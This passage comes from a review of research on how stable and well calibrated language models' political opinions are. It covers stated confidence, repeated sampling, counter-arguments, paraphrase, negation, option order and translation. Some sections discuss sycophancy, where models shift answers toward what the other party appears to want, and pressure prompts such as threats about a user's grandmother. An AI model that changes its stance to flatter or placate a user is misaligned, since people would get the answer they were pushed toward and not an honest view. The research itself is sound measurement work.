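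Pawitan and Holmes tested whether models keep their answers by following up with "Please think again carefully", assuming that a confident model would not change its answer. After that prompt, Mistral Large 2 kept 13 percent of its answers to the questions about causes. It kept 98 percent when the request to reconsider came after a question about confidence and presented double-checking as routine. The gap is so large that the follow-up seems to measure the model's reaction to the request at least as much as its certainty.

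Repeated sampling, which can also stand in for hidden token probabilities, does without any self-report. Xiong and colleagues define consistency as the share of $M$ new answers $\hat{Y}_i$ to the same prompt that match the original answer $\tilde{Y}$:

$$C_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

They also describe a version that samples over paraphrases, but that mixes the effect of wording with the effect of chance.

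### Ninety percent stated, 14 out of 20 observed

Suppose a model agrees with the statement on protectionism and states a certainty of 90 percent. In 20 fresh runs of the same prompt, it agrees 14 times and disagrees 6 times, so its consistency is 70 percent.

The 95 percent interval for this result runs from about 48 to 86 percent, which excludes the model's stated 90 percent. If the model really agreed 90 percent of the time, only about one in 90 sets of 20 runs would contain 14 or fewer agreements. The stated figure therefore overestimates how often the model agrees, by an estimated 20 points.

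If the 90 percent is the strength of the model's approval, it describes only the run in which the model wrote it, and the model might also have written 90 percent in each of the six runs that disagreed. If it is an estimate of public opinion, it is unrelated to the 20 runs.

The result can depend on the sampling temperature and on what counts as the same answer. If "agree" and "disagree" are single tokens and the model agrees 70 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, it will agree about 84 percent of the time at 0.5 and 90 percent at 0.39. Sampling at a low temperature could therefore make an overconfident stated certainty look accurate. If the six other answers had been "strongly agree", the model would still have chosen the same option in 14 runs, but it would have taken the same side in all 20.

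### Stated confidence on factual questions

Most of the evidence on stated confidence comes from questions that have a correct answer. Xiong and colleagues tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found that their stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of five, while their accuracy was much lower. People also favour round numbers, so the models may have learned this pattern from human text.

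Small models were still overconfident in 2026. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability for the same answers.

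Confidence scores can be too high overall and still rank correct answers above wrong ones. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found values of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models on 100 trivia questions. Scoring answers by their agreement with three further samples gave lower values, 0.765 and 0.790. One model made nine errors, and on four of them all the samples agreed with the original answer. Repeated sampling cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, but on a question of opinion the same agreement would simply mean that the model's answer is firm.

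Stated and token confidence agree only loosely. Kumar and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.42 for GPT-4 and values near zero for several weaker models. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found correlations between 0.13 and 0.38 across individual questions. When they sorted the questions into ten groups by token confidence and compared the group averages, most correlations rose above 0.7. Stated certainty may therefore be more useful for comparing groups of questions than for judging a single answer.

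Whether token probability or stated confidence looks like the better measure depends partly on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured token probability. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability averaged 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The better measure clearly switched in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. A political study that compares the two should measure token probability under the same instructions that elicited the stated confidence.

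Confidence also affects what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence on factual questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained more often where its token confidence had been low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 percent. To test causation, the researchers altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases. Gemma abstained 66.5 percent of the time when pushed hardest toward low confidence and 7.0 percent when pushed hardest toward high confidence. Stated confidence correlated with token confidence at only about 0.3 to 0.4, but including it improved predictions of abstention in all four models.

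Stated confidence appears to carry information that token probabilities do not. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activity just after its answer explained a further 38 percent of the variation in stated confidence, beyond what token probabilities could explain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that this information concerns the model's commitment to its answer. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for numerical ratings, compared with about 0.02 for token confidence.

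These results may not carry over to opinions. A model may abstain on a factual question because it lacks evidence, but on abortion or gun control it may abstain because its developer trained it not to take sides, even when its answer probabilities strongly favor one answer. Kumaran's account is still the most promising one for political work, because a model can commit to an opinion as well as to a fact. Half of the experiment needs no answer key, so researchers could ask the model to rate its certainty on each Compass statement and test whether the rating predicts its later choice to commit or abstain.

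### Repeated questioning on political statements

Few studies have asked models to state their certainty about political items. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) included a survey question on how sure the model is about global warming, but this is a question of fact rather than opinion. Studies of opinions have mostly inferred certainty from repeated questioning.

In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine leading models about 107 contested issues, many times each and in several neutral wordings. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95 percent of the answers took the same side. The answers varied more in the other combinations. For example, Claude Opus 4's answers split evenly on whether Ronald Reagan was an effective president, while the other models consistently said he was.

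*PReSS* (Political Response Stability under Stress; Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tested whether models keep a stance when given an argument against it. It used 19 economic statements from the Compass, ten left-wing and nine right-wing, including the one about "predator multinationals", which has no weight in the Compass's own score. The 12 models included Llama 2, OLMo and Qwen 2.5. Since ordinary chat models mostly lean left, the researchers made right-leaning ones by training left-leaning models on about 2,000 examples of right-wing preferences. The published margins of error imply that eight of the models leaned left and four leaned right.

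Each model gave a short opinion in its own words, at temperature zero, on three versions of every statement:

1. The original statement.
2. A rephrased statement with a supporting argument.
3. A negated statement with an argument for the negation.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions meant to compel agreement. A classifier then judged whether each response agreed or disagreed. If the model kept its side throughout, its stance was stable, and if it switched under either argument, its stance was unstable. Combined with the side of the original answer, this gives four classes: stable-left, unstable-left, stable-right and unstable-right. (One table in the paper describes unstable-right as a shift toward the right, but the formula assigns the side from the answer given before any argument.)

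| Class | Left-leaning models | Right-leaning models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-left | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Unstable-left | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Stable-right | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Unstable-right | 17.1% | 21.1% |

Left-leaning models took the right-wing side on 27.6 percent of topics, and 52 percent of their stances were unstable. For right-leaning models, 42 percent were unstable.

The researchers repeated the test with three sets of arguments and gave each topic a stability score, the share of sets under which the model kept its stance. Qwen 2.5 3B, which leans left overall, kept its stance under all three sets on about a quarter of the statements. On many others, it changed sides under most of the sets.

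Stability also predicted how the models responded to further training. After training toward the right, about 58 percent of unstable-left stances and 61 percent of unstable-right stances became stable-right. Stable-left stances became stable-right much less often. Short instructions to answer as a left-wing or right-wing person seldom produced stable stances on both sides of the same topic.

To find out whether instability reflects uncertainty, Kabir and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy. This measure applies the idea of response entropy to free text. The model writes about 20 responses to one prompt $x$, software groups those with the same meaning into clusters $C_i$, and the entropy is calculated over the clusters:

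$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

Twenty differently worded responses that all make the same point form one cluster and have an entropy of zero. If 14 responses agree and 6 disagree, and each group forms a single cluster, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Clusters group responses by meaning rather than political side, so two responses that oppose a policy for different reasons may fall into different clusters.

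Semantic entropy separated unstable from stable topics with an AUROC of up to 0.78. The paper calls this a strong correlation, but 0.78 is the best model's result, and with 19 topics its standard error is roughly 0.1. The other entropy measures exceeded 0.6 for most models. Uncertain answers seem to change more easily, but uncertainty leaves much of the instability unexplained.

Some of the rest may come from the test itself. The third version of each statement both negates it and adds an argument. A model that tends to agree with any statement would agree with the original and with its negation, so PReSS would record a change of side even if the argument had no effect. Showing the negated statement without an argument would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the argument.

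### Low certainty, openness or deference

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model changes its answer in response to an argument. Xiong and colleagues used misleading hints to test uncertainty, reasoning that unsure people waver more. Triedman and Shmatikov call a similar response open-mindedness. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, calls it sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to what the other party appears to want.

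Low certainty would explain the pattern if models changed sides mainly on statements where their answers were already divided. The entropy result partly supports this. But Kaur gave four models arguments for and against all 62 Compass statements and found that answers could be consistent over repeated runs and still change when the model was shown an argument. The results also depend on which models and arguments are used. "Charity is better than social security as a means of helping the genuinely disadvantaged" is an example of a stable-left stance in PReSS, but it is on Kaur's list of the statements where models changed most.

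If models are open to reasons, good arguments should move them more than bad ones. Kaur tested this with arguments that people had rated for quality, and found that an argument's strength influenced how often the models moved in its direction. This result fits openness at least as well as sycophancy. Other studies use prompts with almost no reasoning. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) told a model with a pro-Russian answer that Ukraine "says the 2022 invasion violated sovereignty", then asked again who was justified. The model very likely already had that information, so switching sides would be weak evidence of openness.

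There is also no agreed standard for how far a model's opinions should shift in response to arguments. Triedman and Shmatikov deliberately set none, and point out that openness to arguments also makes a model easier to manipulate. Some shifts are hard to explain. For example, one-sided arguments against a ban on TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2 percent more favourable to the ban.

Deference depends on who disagrees, and *Who Flips?* (2026) removes this social pressure by presenting counter-arguments without a user who objects. It compares anonymous arguments with ones attributed to the model itself in an earlier session. It uses factual questions, where giving way to a wrong argument is clearly an error. A political version would also need one condition in which a user offers the same argument and another in which a user objects without giving a reason. If the objection alone changed the model's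 answers as much as the argument did, deference would be the better explanation.

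## Whether answers survive paraphrase, negation and reordering

Unlike a counter-argument, a new wording of the same question gives a model no reason to change sides. If a model supports a policy under one wording and opposes it under another, neither answer is good evidence of a stance on the policy.

### Six ways to change a question

The table shows six changes to the example statement from *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026): "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry."

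| Change | Example | What a coherent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instruction | "What is your view on" replaces "What is your opinion on" | Takes the same side |
| Reword the statement | "Event organizers should have the right to ask for proof of vaccination at the door" | Takes the same side |
| Negate the statement | "... should not be able to request ..." | Takes the opposite side |
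| Replace it with its opposite | "... should be unable to request ..." | Takes the opposite side |
| Reorder the options | "Disagree" comes before "agree" | Takes the same side |
| Translate | The whole prompt is in Polish | Takes the same side |

Rewording the instruction doesn't change the political content, so any effect on the answers comes from how the question is asked. A statement can be reversed by adding a small word such as "not", or by using words with the opposite meaning. Some opposites leave room for a middle position, so a coherent model could reject both statements. For example, a person who likes taxes as they are will reject both "Taxes should rise" and "Taxes should fall".

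### Changed sides and pairwise agreement

The simplest measure of paraphrase coherence is the rate of changed sides. Let $s_i$ be the side a model takes on statement $i$ (+1 for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing) and $s_i'$ its side on the variant. Let $r$ be +1 if the variant keeps the meaning and −1 if it reverses it. Over $n$ statements, the rate is:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{s_i' \neq r\,s_i\}$$

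Some studies that use more than two wordings count a statement as unstable if any wording produces a different side from the others. The number of statements counted as unstable then grows with the number of wordings. If each of ten wordings had an independent 5 percent chance of producing the less common side, about 40 percent of statements would count as unstable.

Pairwise agreement is less sensitive to a single deviation. It is the share of all pairs of wordings on which the model takes the same side, after the researcher has flipped the answers to reversed versions. If $k$ of $K$ wordings fall on one side, it equals:

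$$A = \frac{k(k-1) + (K-k)(K-k-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

A nine-to-one split gives 0.80 and a five-to-five split gives 0.44, although both would count as one unstable statement.

A model that agrees with nearly everything will have high pairwise agreement on paraphrases whatever they mean. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce, given how often the model picks each side:

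$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On reversed statements a coherent model should have a negative kappa, but kappa can reach −1 only if the model agrees with exactly half of the originals. If the model agrees with 80 percent of them, even reversing every answer yields a kappa of only −0.47.

### Yes-saying

Suppose a model agrees with a statement with a probability of 0.8 and with its negation with a probability of 0.5. If "agree" and "disagree" are the only options, the two probabilities should add up to 1, because agreeing with the negation means rejecting the original. Here they add up to 1.3, and the excess of 0.3 indicates yes-saying. To estimate support for the policy, the researcher averages the probability of supporting it under the two versions:

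$$\text{support} = \frac{0.8 + (1 - 0.5)}{2} = 0.65$$

This balanced estimate assumes that yes-saying adds the same amount, 0.15, to both answers. If instead the model says yes regardless of content in 30 percent of runs and responds to the content in the rest, its support in the rest would be 0.71. Either way, the model favours the policy, but less strongly than its agreement with the original statement alone suggested.

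Overlooking the word "not" can produce a similar excess. A model that agrees with a statement at 0.8 and overlooks the negation would also agree with the negated version at 0.8, for a sum of 1.6. The two explanations predict different sums for statements that the model opposes. If it agrees with such a statement at 0.2 and overlooks the negation, the sum is 0.4, whereas yes-saying still pushes the sum above 1. Over a set with about as many statements that the model favours as statements that it opposes, the effect of overlooked negations averages out and the effect of yes-saying remains.

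Yes-saying is common among people answering surveys on subjects from politics to personality. One explanation is that respondents avoid contradicting a questionnaire they presume to be authoritative. Language models may instead tend to say "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed answers to about 38,000 question variations and found that models leaned towards "no", whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. That fits the two models in Barmettler's study that rejected nearly every Swiss referendum. The same arithmetic detects this habit, because the two probabilities then add up to less than 1.

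An early Political Compass study shows why the correction is necessary. Röttger and colleagues report that when Hartmann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a negated version of the test, it stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant but scored much closer to the centre than on the original. A tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content could cause this gap, because negating a statement reverses the political meaning of agreeing with it. The model may also have missed some of the negations.

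### The Compass experiments of 2024

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier papers that used the Political Compass Test and found that only three had tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. In January 2024, they tested up to ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, all at temperature zero, and changed one feature of the test at a time.

They first removed the forced choice but still listed the four options. Zephyr, a variant of Mistral, and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT model gave one. Llama 2 7B gave valid answers to 6.5 percent of the propositions, Llama 2 13B to 45.2 percent, and a version of Mistral 7B, the most compliant model, to 75.8 percent. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid responses. In 95, the model emphasised that it could not hold an opinion, and in 63 it presented arguments for both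 sides. Only 6 were outright refusals.

The next experiment varied how strongly the prompt pushed the model to choose an option. The mildest instruction was "Only answer with the label." Stronger versions told the model that it had to pick an option, then added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and finally that the user's grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models rarely gave a valid answer under any of these instructions, while GPT-3.5 gave one at least 80.6 percent of the time. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with those that mentioned consequences. The choice of instruction therefore affects which models produce a score.

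Röttger and colleagues tested the two models that had complied most, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, with ten versions of the opening question, leaving the propositions unchanged. Across these versions, Mistral both agreed and disagreed with 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so with 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, but their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass site's 2020 chart.

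Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post expressing an opinion on the proposition, and told the models to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then classified each text, with at least 99 percent accuracy on a hand-labelled sample. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Most of these changes were towards the right on the economic axis and the libertarian side on the social axis. But since no proposition changed from "disagree" to "agree", free text seems to have made the models less ready to agree, and the political shift may simply follow from which propositions they had agreed with before.

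Free-text answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. Across ten versions of the writing task, Mistral contradicted itself on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13. Both were slightly more consistent than in multiple choice, but Röttger and colleagues caution that this may reflect the models' general tendency to disagree when answering in free text.

At temperature zero, a model's answer switches from agree to disagree if its probability of agreeing falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The counts of 14 and 23 may therefore include propositions where this probability was already close to 0.5, as well as ones where the wording had a large effect. Repeated sampling at a nonzero temperature can distinguish these cases.

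### Statements that pass every test

Ceron and colleagues built such a test in the same year. Their 239 statements come from voting advice questionnaires for elections between 2021 and 2023 in Poland, Hungary, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement, and native speakers wrote a negation and an opposite. Translated into English, the full set had 1,434 statements. The researchers combined these with six instructions, three asking for the model's own position and three presenting a neutral classification task. They also reversed the order of the answer labels in each instruction.

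They drew 30 answers per prompt and calculated a 95 percent interval for the share of positive ones. A model took a clear side only if that interval excluded both 0.45 and 0.55, which requires about 22 of the 30 answers to agree. A statement passed all tests under a given instruction if the model:

1. took a clear side on it,
2. took the same side on the paraphrases,
3. took the opposite side on the negation,
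4. took the opposite side on the semantic opposite,
5. took the same side when the labels changed places.

Llama 2 70B took a clear side on more than 80 percent of statements, compared with about 40 percent for Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 11B. Six students also answered 50 of the statements, in four versions each, as a human comparison. The first three columns of the table give kappa on those 50 statements. The last column gives the share of all statements on which a model took the same side under all six instructions.

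| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite | Same side under all instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 35.9% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 66.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 74.8% |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | not tested |

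Llama 2 70B matched the students on paraphrases but did far worse than they did on reversals, so a study that reported only paraphrases would have rated it as reliable as a person. On the full set, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B did no better on reversals than random answers would. Part of the gap between models and students could come from kappa itself, which could not get as negative if the models agreed with more of the original statements.

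Larger models were generally more reliable, but not always. Flan-T5 11B often outperformed the larger Llama 2 13B, and GPT-3.5 did better than Llama 2 70B on reversals over the full set. The base models tested gave no reliable answers.

The researchers checked whether a tendency to agree could explain the models' political lean on the statements that passed every test. Left-wing and centre parties had agreed with most of the questionnaire statements, while right-wing parties had disagreed with most, so a model that always agreed would look left-wing or centrist. The researchers therefore examined agreements and disagreements separately. When Llama 2 70B disagreed with a statement, it still matched left-wing parties about four times as often as right-wing ones. The researchers conclude that a left lean is reliable only for the largest models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5.

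The medium and large models combined left-leaning positions with support for law and order. They also moderately supported liberal economic policy and restrictive public finance, which Europeans usually associate with the right. Only Flan-T5 favoured an open foreign policy. In most areas the two small models had fewer than six reliable statements, so a score near zero there could mean either a balanced position or a lack of usable answers.

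The pass-all-tests rule discards every statement that a model answers inconsistently, so the profile describes only its consistent answers. These answers do seem to generalise. Although the rule is applied within a single instruction, the statements that passed also gave more similar results across instructions for every model except GPT-3.5.

### Whether newer models are steadier

Huang and colleagues repeated part of this work on newer models, Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) and Qwen 3 (4B and 14B). They replaced the free paraphrases with controlled grammatical changes. They made active sentences passive, moved the emphasis ("It is the vaccination certificate that ..."), or replaced a verb with a longer phrase ("make a request for"). They kept the negations and opposites from the original collection.

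The models changed sides most often on negations and opposites, and hardly ever when a longer phrase replaced a verb. Gemma 3 4B changed sides on 3.5 to 27.0 percent of statements, depending on the rewrite, and the 12B version on 0 to 19.0 percent. Qwen changed sides on 0 to 23.0 percent at 4B and 0 to 14.3 percent at 14B.

The larger models appear more consistent, but the calculation includes only statements on which a model took a clear side under both wordings. Gemma 3 4B did so on nearly every prompt, and the 12B model on only slightly more than half. If a larger model moves from "agree" to neutral when the wording changes, the statement is excluded instead of counting against the model. The rate of changed sides is therefore easier to interpret alongside the share of statements included.

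To find where in the model the answers change, the researchers copied internal activity from its run on the original statement into its run on the rewritten one. Copying the output of the middle-to-late layers at the last position of the prompt often restored the original answer. This worked much the same way whether the rewrite kept the meaning or reversed it, which suggests that both kinds of rewrite change the answer through a shared route. The result does not show where the model's processing of the sentence first goes wrong.

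*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The study changed the questions and answer options in ten ways, including typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases, and asked every version 25 times, in 167,400 simulated interviews. Paraphrasing a whole question usually changed the answers more than replacing five of its words with synonyms. Paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together changed the answers most in eight of the nine models.

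Larger models were again more consistent overall. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often reproduced their original answers exactly on more than half of the questions, while Llama 3.2 1B did so on fewer than 5 percent on average. But consistency did not depend only on size. When the options were reversed, Mistral 7B reproduced its answers on 68 percent of questions, almost as many as Gemini (69 percent) and more than Llama 3.3 70B (50 percent).

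The measure is also strict, because it requires the 25 answers to have exactly the same distribution before and after the change. A model that picks one option 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent would match its own earlier distribution only about 19 percent of the time, even with an identical prompt. Since the smaller models also varied more from run to run, some of their apparent sensitivity to wording is due to chance.

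Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, studied older models, from 2023 and early 2024, but used a measure that removes yes-saying. They took 89 statements from the Compass and from surveys of values, and had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a political opposite of each. With ten opening instructions and three runs, this gave 88,110 responses from 11 models. If $A_R$ and $D_R$ are the shares of right-wing statements a model agrees and disagrees with, and $A_L$ and $D_L$ the same for left-wing statements, the bias is:

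$$\text{Bias} = \frac{(A_R - D_R) - (A_L - D_L)}{2}$$

A model that agrees with everything scores zero, because its agreement with left-wing statements cancels out its agreement with right-wing ones. By this measure, most instruction-tuned models stayed on the left whatever the instruction, and GPT-3.5, which moved most, generally moved further left. The base models were less consistent. Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "Please respond". Post-training therefore seems to have moved the models to the left and made the side they take depend less on the instruction.

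In the most recent results, larger models are not always more consistent. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured how consistently models judged politicians' social media posts across five prompts. Consistency rose steadily with size in only one of four model families, DeepSeek, from 22.6 percent at 1.5B to 46.5 percent at 14B. In the Llama family, it was 37.4 percent at 1B, 36.9 percent at 3B and 62.0 percent at 8B.

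Evidence on the leading commercial models is thinner. In Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment with several neutral wordings, most combinations of model and issue fell short of 95 percent agreement, but that figure reflects both changes in wording and random variation in the answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) covers systems up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and reports no steady rise in consistency from release to release, but it measures consistency between answers to politically opposed prompts rather than across paraphrases. Larger models are often more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, but these studies do not establish that newer models are more consistent than older ones of similar size.

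### Reordering the options

Option order affects newer models too. In all nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested, moving an answer from first place to last made the model choose it more often. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found significant shifts in every model when the options ran in reverse order, or when the model had to answer with a number instead of the full text.

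An earlier paper, *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*, gave 43 models questions from a large American census survey and also found that the order and labels of the options governed their answers. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarises this work as showing that answers move towards a uniform distribution when researchers correct for these effects. Much of what looked like an opinion was therefore a response to how the options were ordered and labelled.

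Some models favour the last option and others the first label, so no single correction fits all of them. Randomising both the order and the labels removes the need to know a model's preference in advance. Reversing the order alone is enough to reveal a preference for one position when there are two options, but in a longer list it leaves the middle options close to where they were.

### Translation

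Translating the test can change a model's answers even when rewording the instruction within each language barely does. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Compass to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 versions of the instruction in each. The two Aya Expanse models' answers varied little across the instructions but substantially between languages. Aya Expanse 8B scored in the authoritarian-right quadrant in Turkish, while nearly all the models scored in the libertarian-left quadrant in English.

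With the larger version, Aya Expanse 32B, most languages clustered in the libertarian-left quadrant, yet more pairs of languages differed significantly on the social axis (53 of 91, against 28 for the 8B version). Both can be true because a smaller gap between languages is enough to reach statistical significance when wording causes less variation within each language. The number of significant pairs is therefore a poor measure of how far apart the languages are.

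Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) also found large shifts in some newer models in *The Hidden Bias*, which uses a scale from −1 (left or libertarian) to +1 (right or authoritarian). In English, GPT-4.1 mini scored −0.83 on the economic axis and −0.73 on the social axis. In Czech, the scores rose by 0.49 and 0.57, which moved the model close to the centre but not past it. Italian moved DeepSeek Coder V2 by 0.48 on the economic axis, and French moved Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.24.

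The language of a prompt is also evidence about who is asking. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* reports that, on disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. So a change under translation could come from an inexact translation, different training text in each language, or an inference about the user. Asking in Czech while stating that the user is British would help isolate the effect of that inference.

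### Do the variants ask the same question?

A low score for paraphrase coherence indicates a fault in the model only if the variants mean the same thing, and some differ slightly. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" can imply that they should not request anything else. Asking how a model "feels" about a proposition invites a different kind of answer from asking for its "verdict". Two of the ten instructions in Faulborn and colleagues' study asked whether the statement was true, which is an odd question to ask about a policy and may have a different answer from whether the policy is good.

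Answers that seem contradictory can be compatible. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, and also that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. A person could hold both views by wanting more generous support with a work requirement, though Faulborn and colleagues present the two answers as an effect of framing.

Differences in meaning cannot explain every change in answers. Reordering the options does not change what a question means, and asking for "thoughts" instead of a "view" hardly does. For other rewordings, human checks help establish whether the meaning stayed the same. Native speakers read a sample of the paraphrases in Ceron and colleagues' collection, and Huang and colleagues checked all the rewrites they had generated. The students' kappa of 0.90 on paraphrases is stronger evidence, because the students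 treated those versions as the same question.

*Whose Side Are You On?* compared several ways of prompting Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 cases and concluded that disagreement between methods does not necessarily mean the model's stance is unstable. A forced label and a free reply may capture different parts of a qualified position.

### Single answers and the overall position

A model can give contradictory answers to individual statements while its overall political position stays the same. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions but stayed in the same political quadrant, and Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with parliamentary votes. If rewording pushes some answers to the left and others to the right, an average over dozens of statements will hardly change.

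An average across statements can support the claim that a model's answers lean left even when a third of them are unstable, but it cannot support the claim that the model favours higher taxes on the rich. Users usually ask about one issue at a time, so stability on single statements matters more to them than a stable quadrant.

Averaging also fails when one cause shifts every answer. A tendency to answer no does not cancel out when the items are unbalanced, as on the Compass's social axis, and a change of language can shift the whole set. Quadrants are also a coarse measure, since a model's score can move across most of a quadrant and stay inside it. Kamal and colleagues found that Röttger and colleagues' ten instructions significantly changed the economic scores of four newer small models, which a report of quadrants alone could miss.

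### People also change their answers

Survey research contradicts Kamal and colleagues' assertion that people do not change their answers to such tests when the framing changes. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62 percent of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent of a similar group said that it should forbid them. "Not allow" and "forbid" are as close in meaning as most of the variants in the model studies.

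Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. One of the two main explanations political scientists have given for such instability is that many respondents have no real opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises how these answers, called non-attitudes, differ from opinions: they do not predict behaviour, do not correlate with related attitudes and are not consistent over time.

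John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered another account in 1992. They argued that most people hold considerations on both sides of an issue and answer from whichever come to mind when they hear the question. A new wording brings different considerations to mind, so the answer can change even if the person isn't guessing.

A model that disclaims any opinion until a prompt forces it to choose, and then changes sides with the wording, resembles Converse's respondents. Zaller and Feldman's account is closer to how Röttger and colleagues interpret their results. On some propositions the models gave the same answer under every prompt, and on others each prompt seemed to draw from a wider distribution of opinions. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by testing whether particular wordings move the answer in a predictable direction, a pattern that considerations would produce but guessing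 would not.

People also give unstable answers, but that does not make the models' instability harmless, because the amounts and causes may differ. Röttger and colleagues consider instability "clearly much more extreme" in models, though they did not give people the same ten instructions. According to *Probable but Not Valid*, research that compared models directly with survey respondents found that models did not show the usual human response biases, including yes-saying, and reacted to changes that do not affect human answers. Rupprecht and colleagues found that models partly resemble people in favouring the last option, which people tend to do when an interviewer reads the list aloud.

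*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) points out that people keep their experiences and political identities when a question does not mention them, whereas a simulated respondent has only the identity that the prompt supplies. Removing a cue from the prompt therefore tests the measurement procedure but does not show whether people lack the same consideration.

The six students in Ceron and colleagues' study are the closest human baseline on the same political statements, but the comparison probably overstates their consistency relative to the models'. Each student answered all four versions of a statement in one questionnaire and could recognise a repeated topic and stay consistent on purpose, while the models answered each version separately. A fairer test would give each version to a different random group of people, as Rugg did, and compare the shift between groups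 with the shift in a model's answer probabilities.

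## Open-ended answers, neutral answers and refusals

People ask chatbots to write an essay, explain an issue or say whom to vote for, and seldom give them a list of policy statements with four answer options. A questionnaire score therefore matters to these users only if it predicts what the model writes in response to such requests.

### From a questionnaire score to an essay

Questionnaires seem to predict the general direction of a model's writing better than its stance on any one issue. Questionnaires and studies of English-language writing both place most models left of centre. But in the 2024 Compass experiments, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B each reversed about a third of their answers when the format changed from multiple choice to free text. Sakhawat and colleagues found that a model's questionnaire position did not significantly predict its errors in a political classification task. That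 is only weak evidence about essays, because classifying a text is a different task from writing one.

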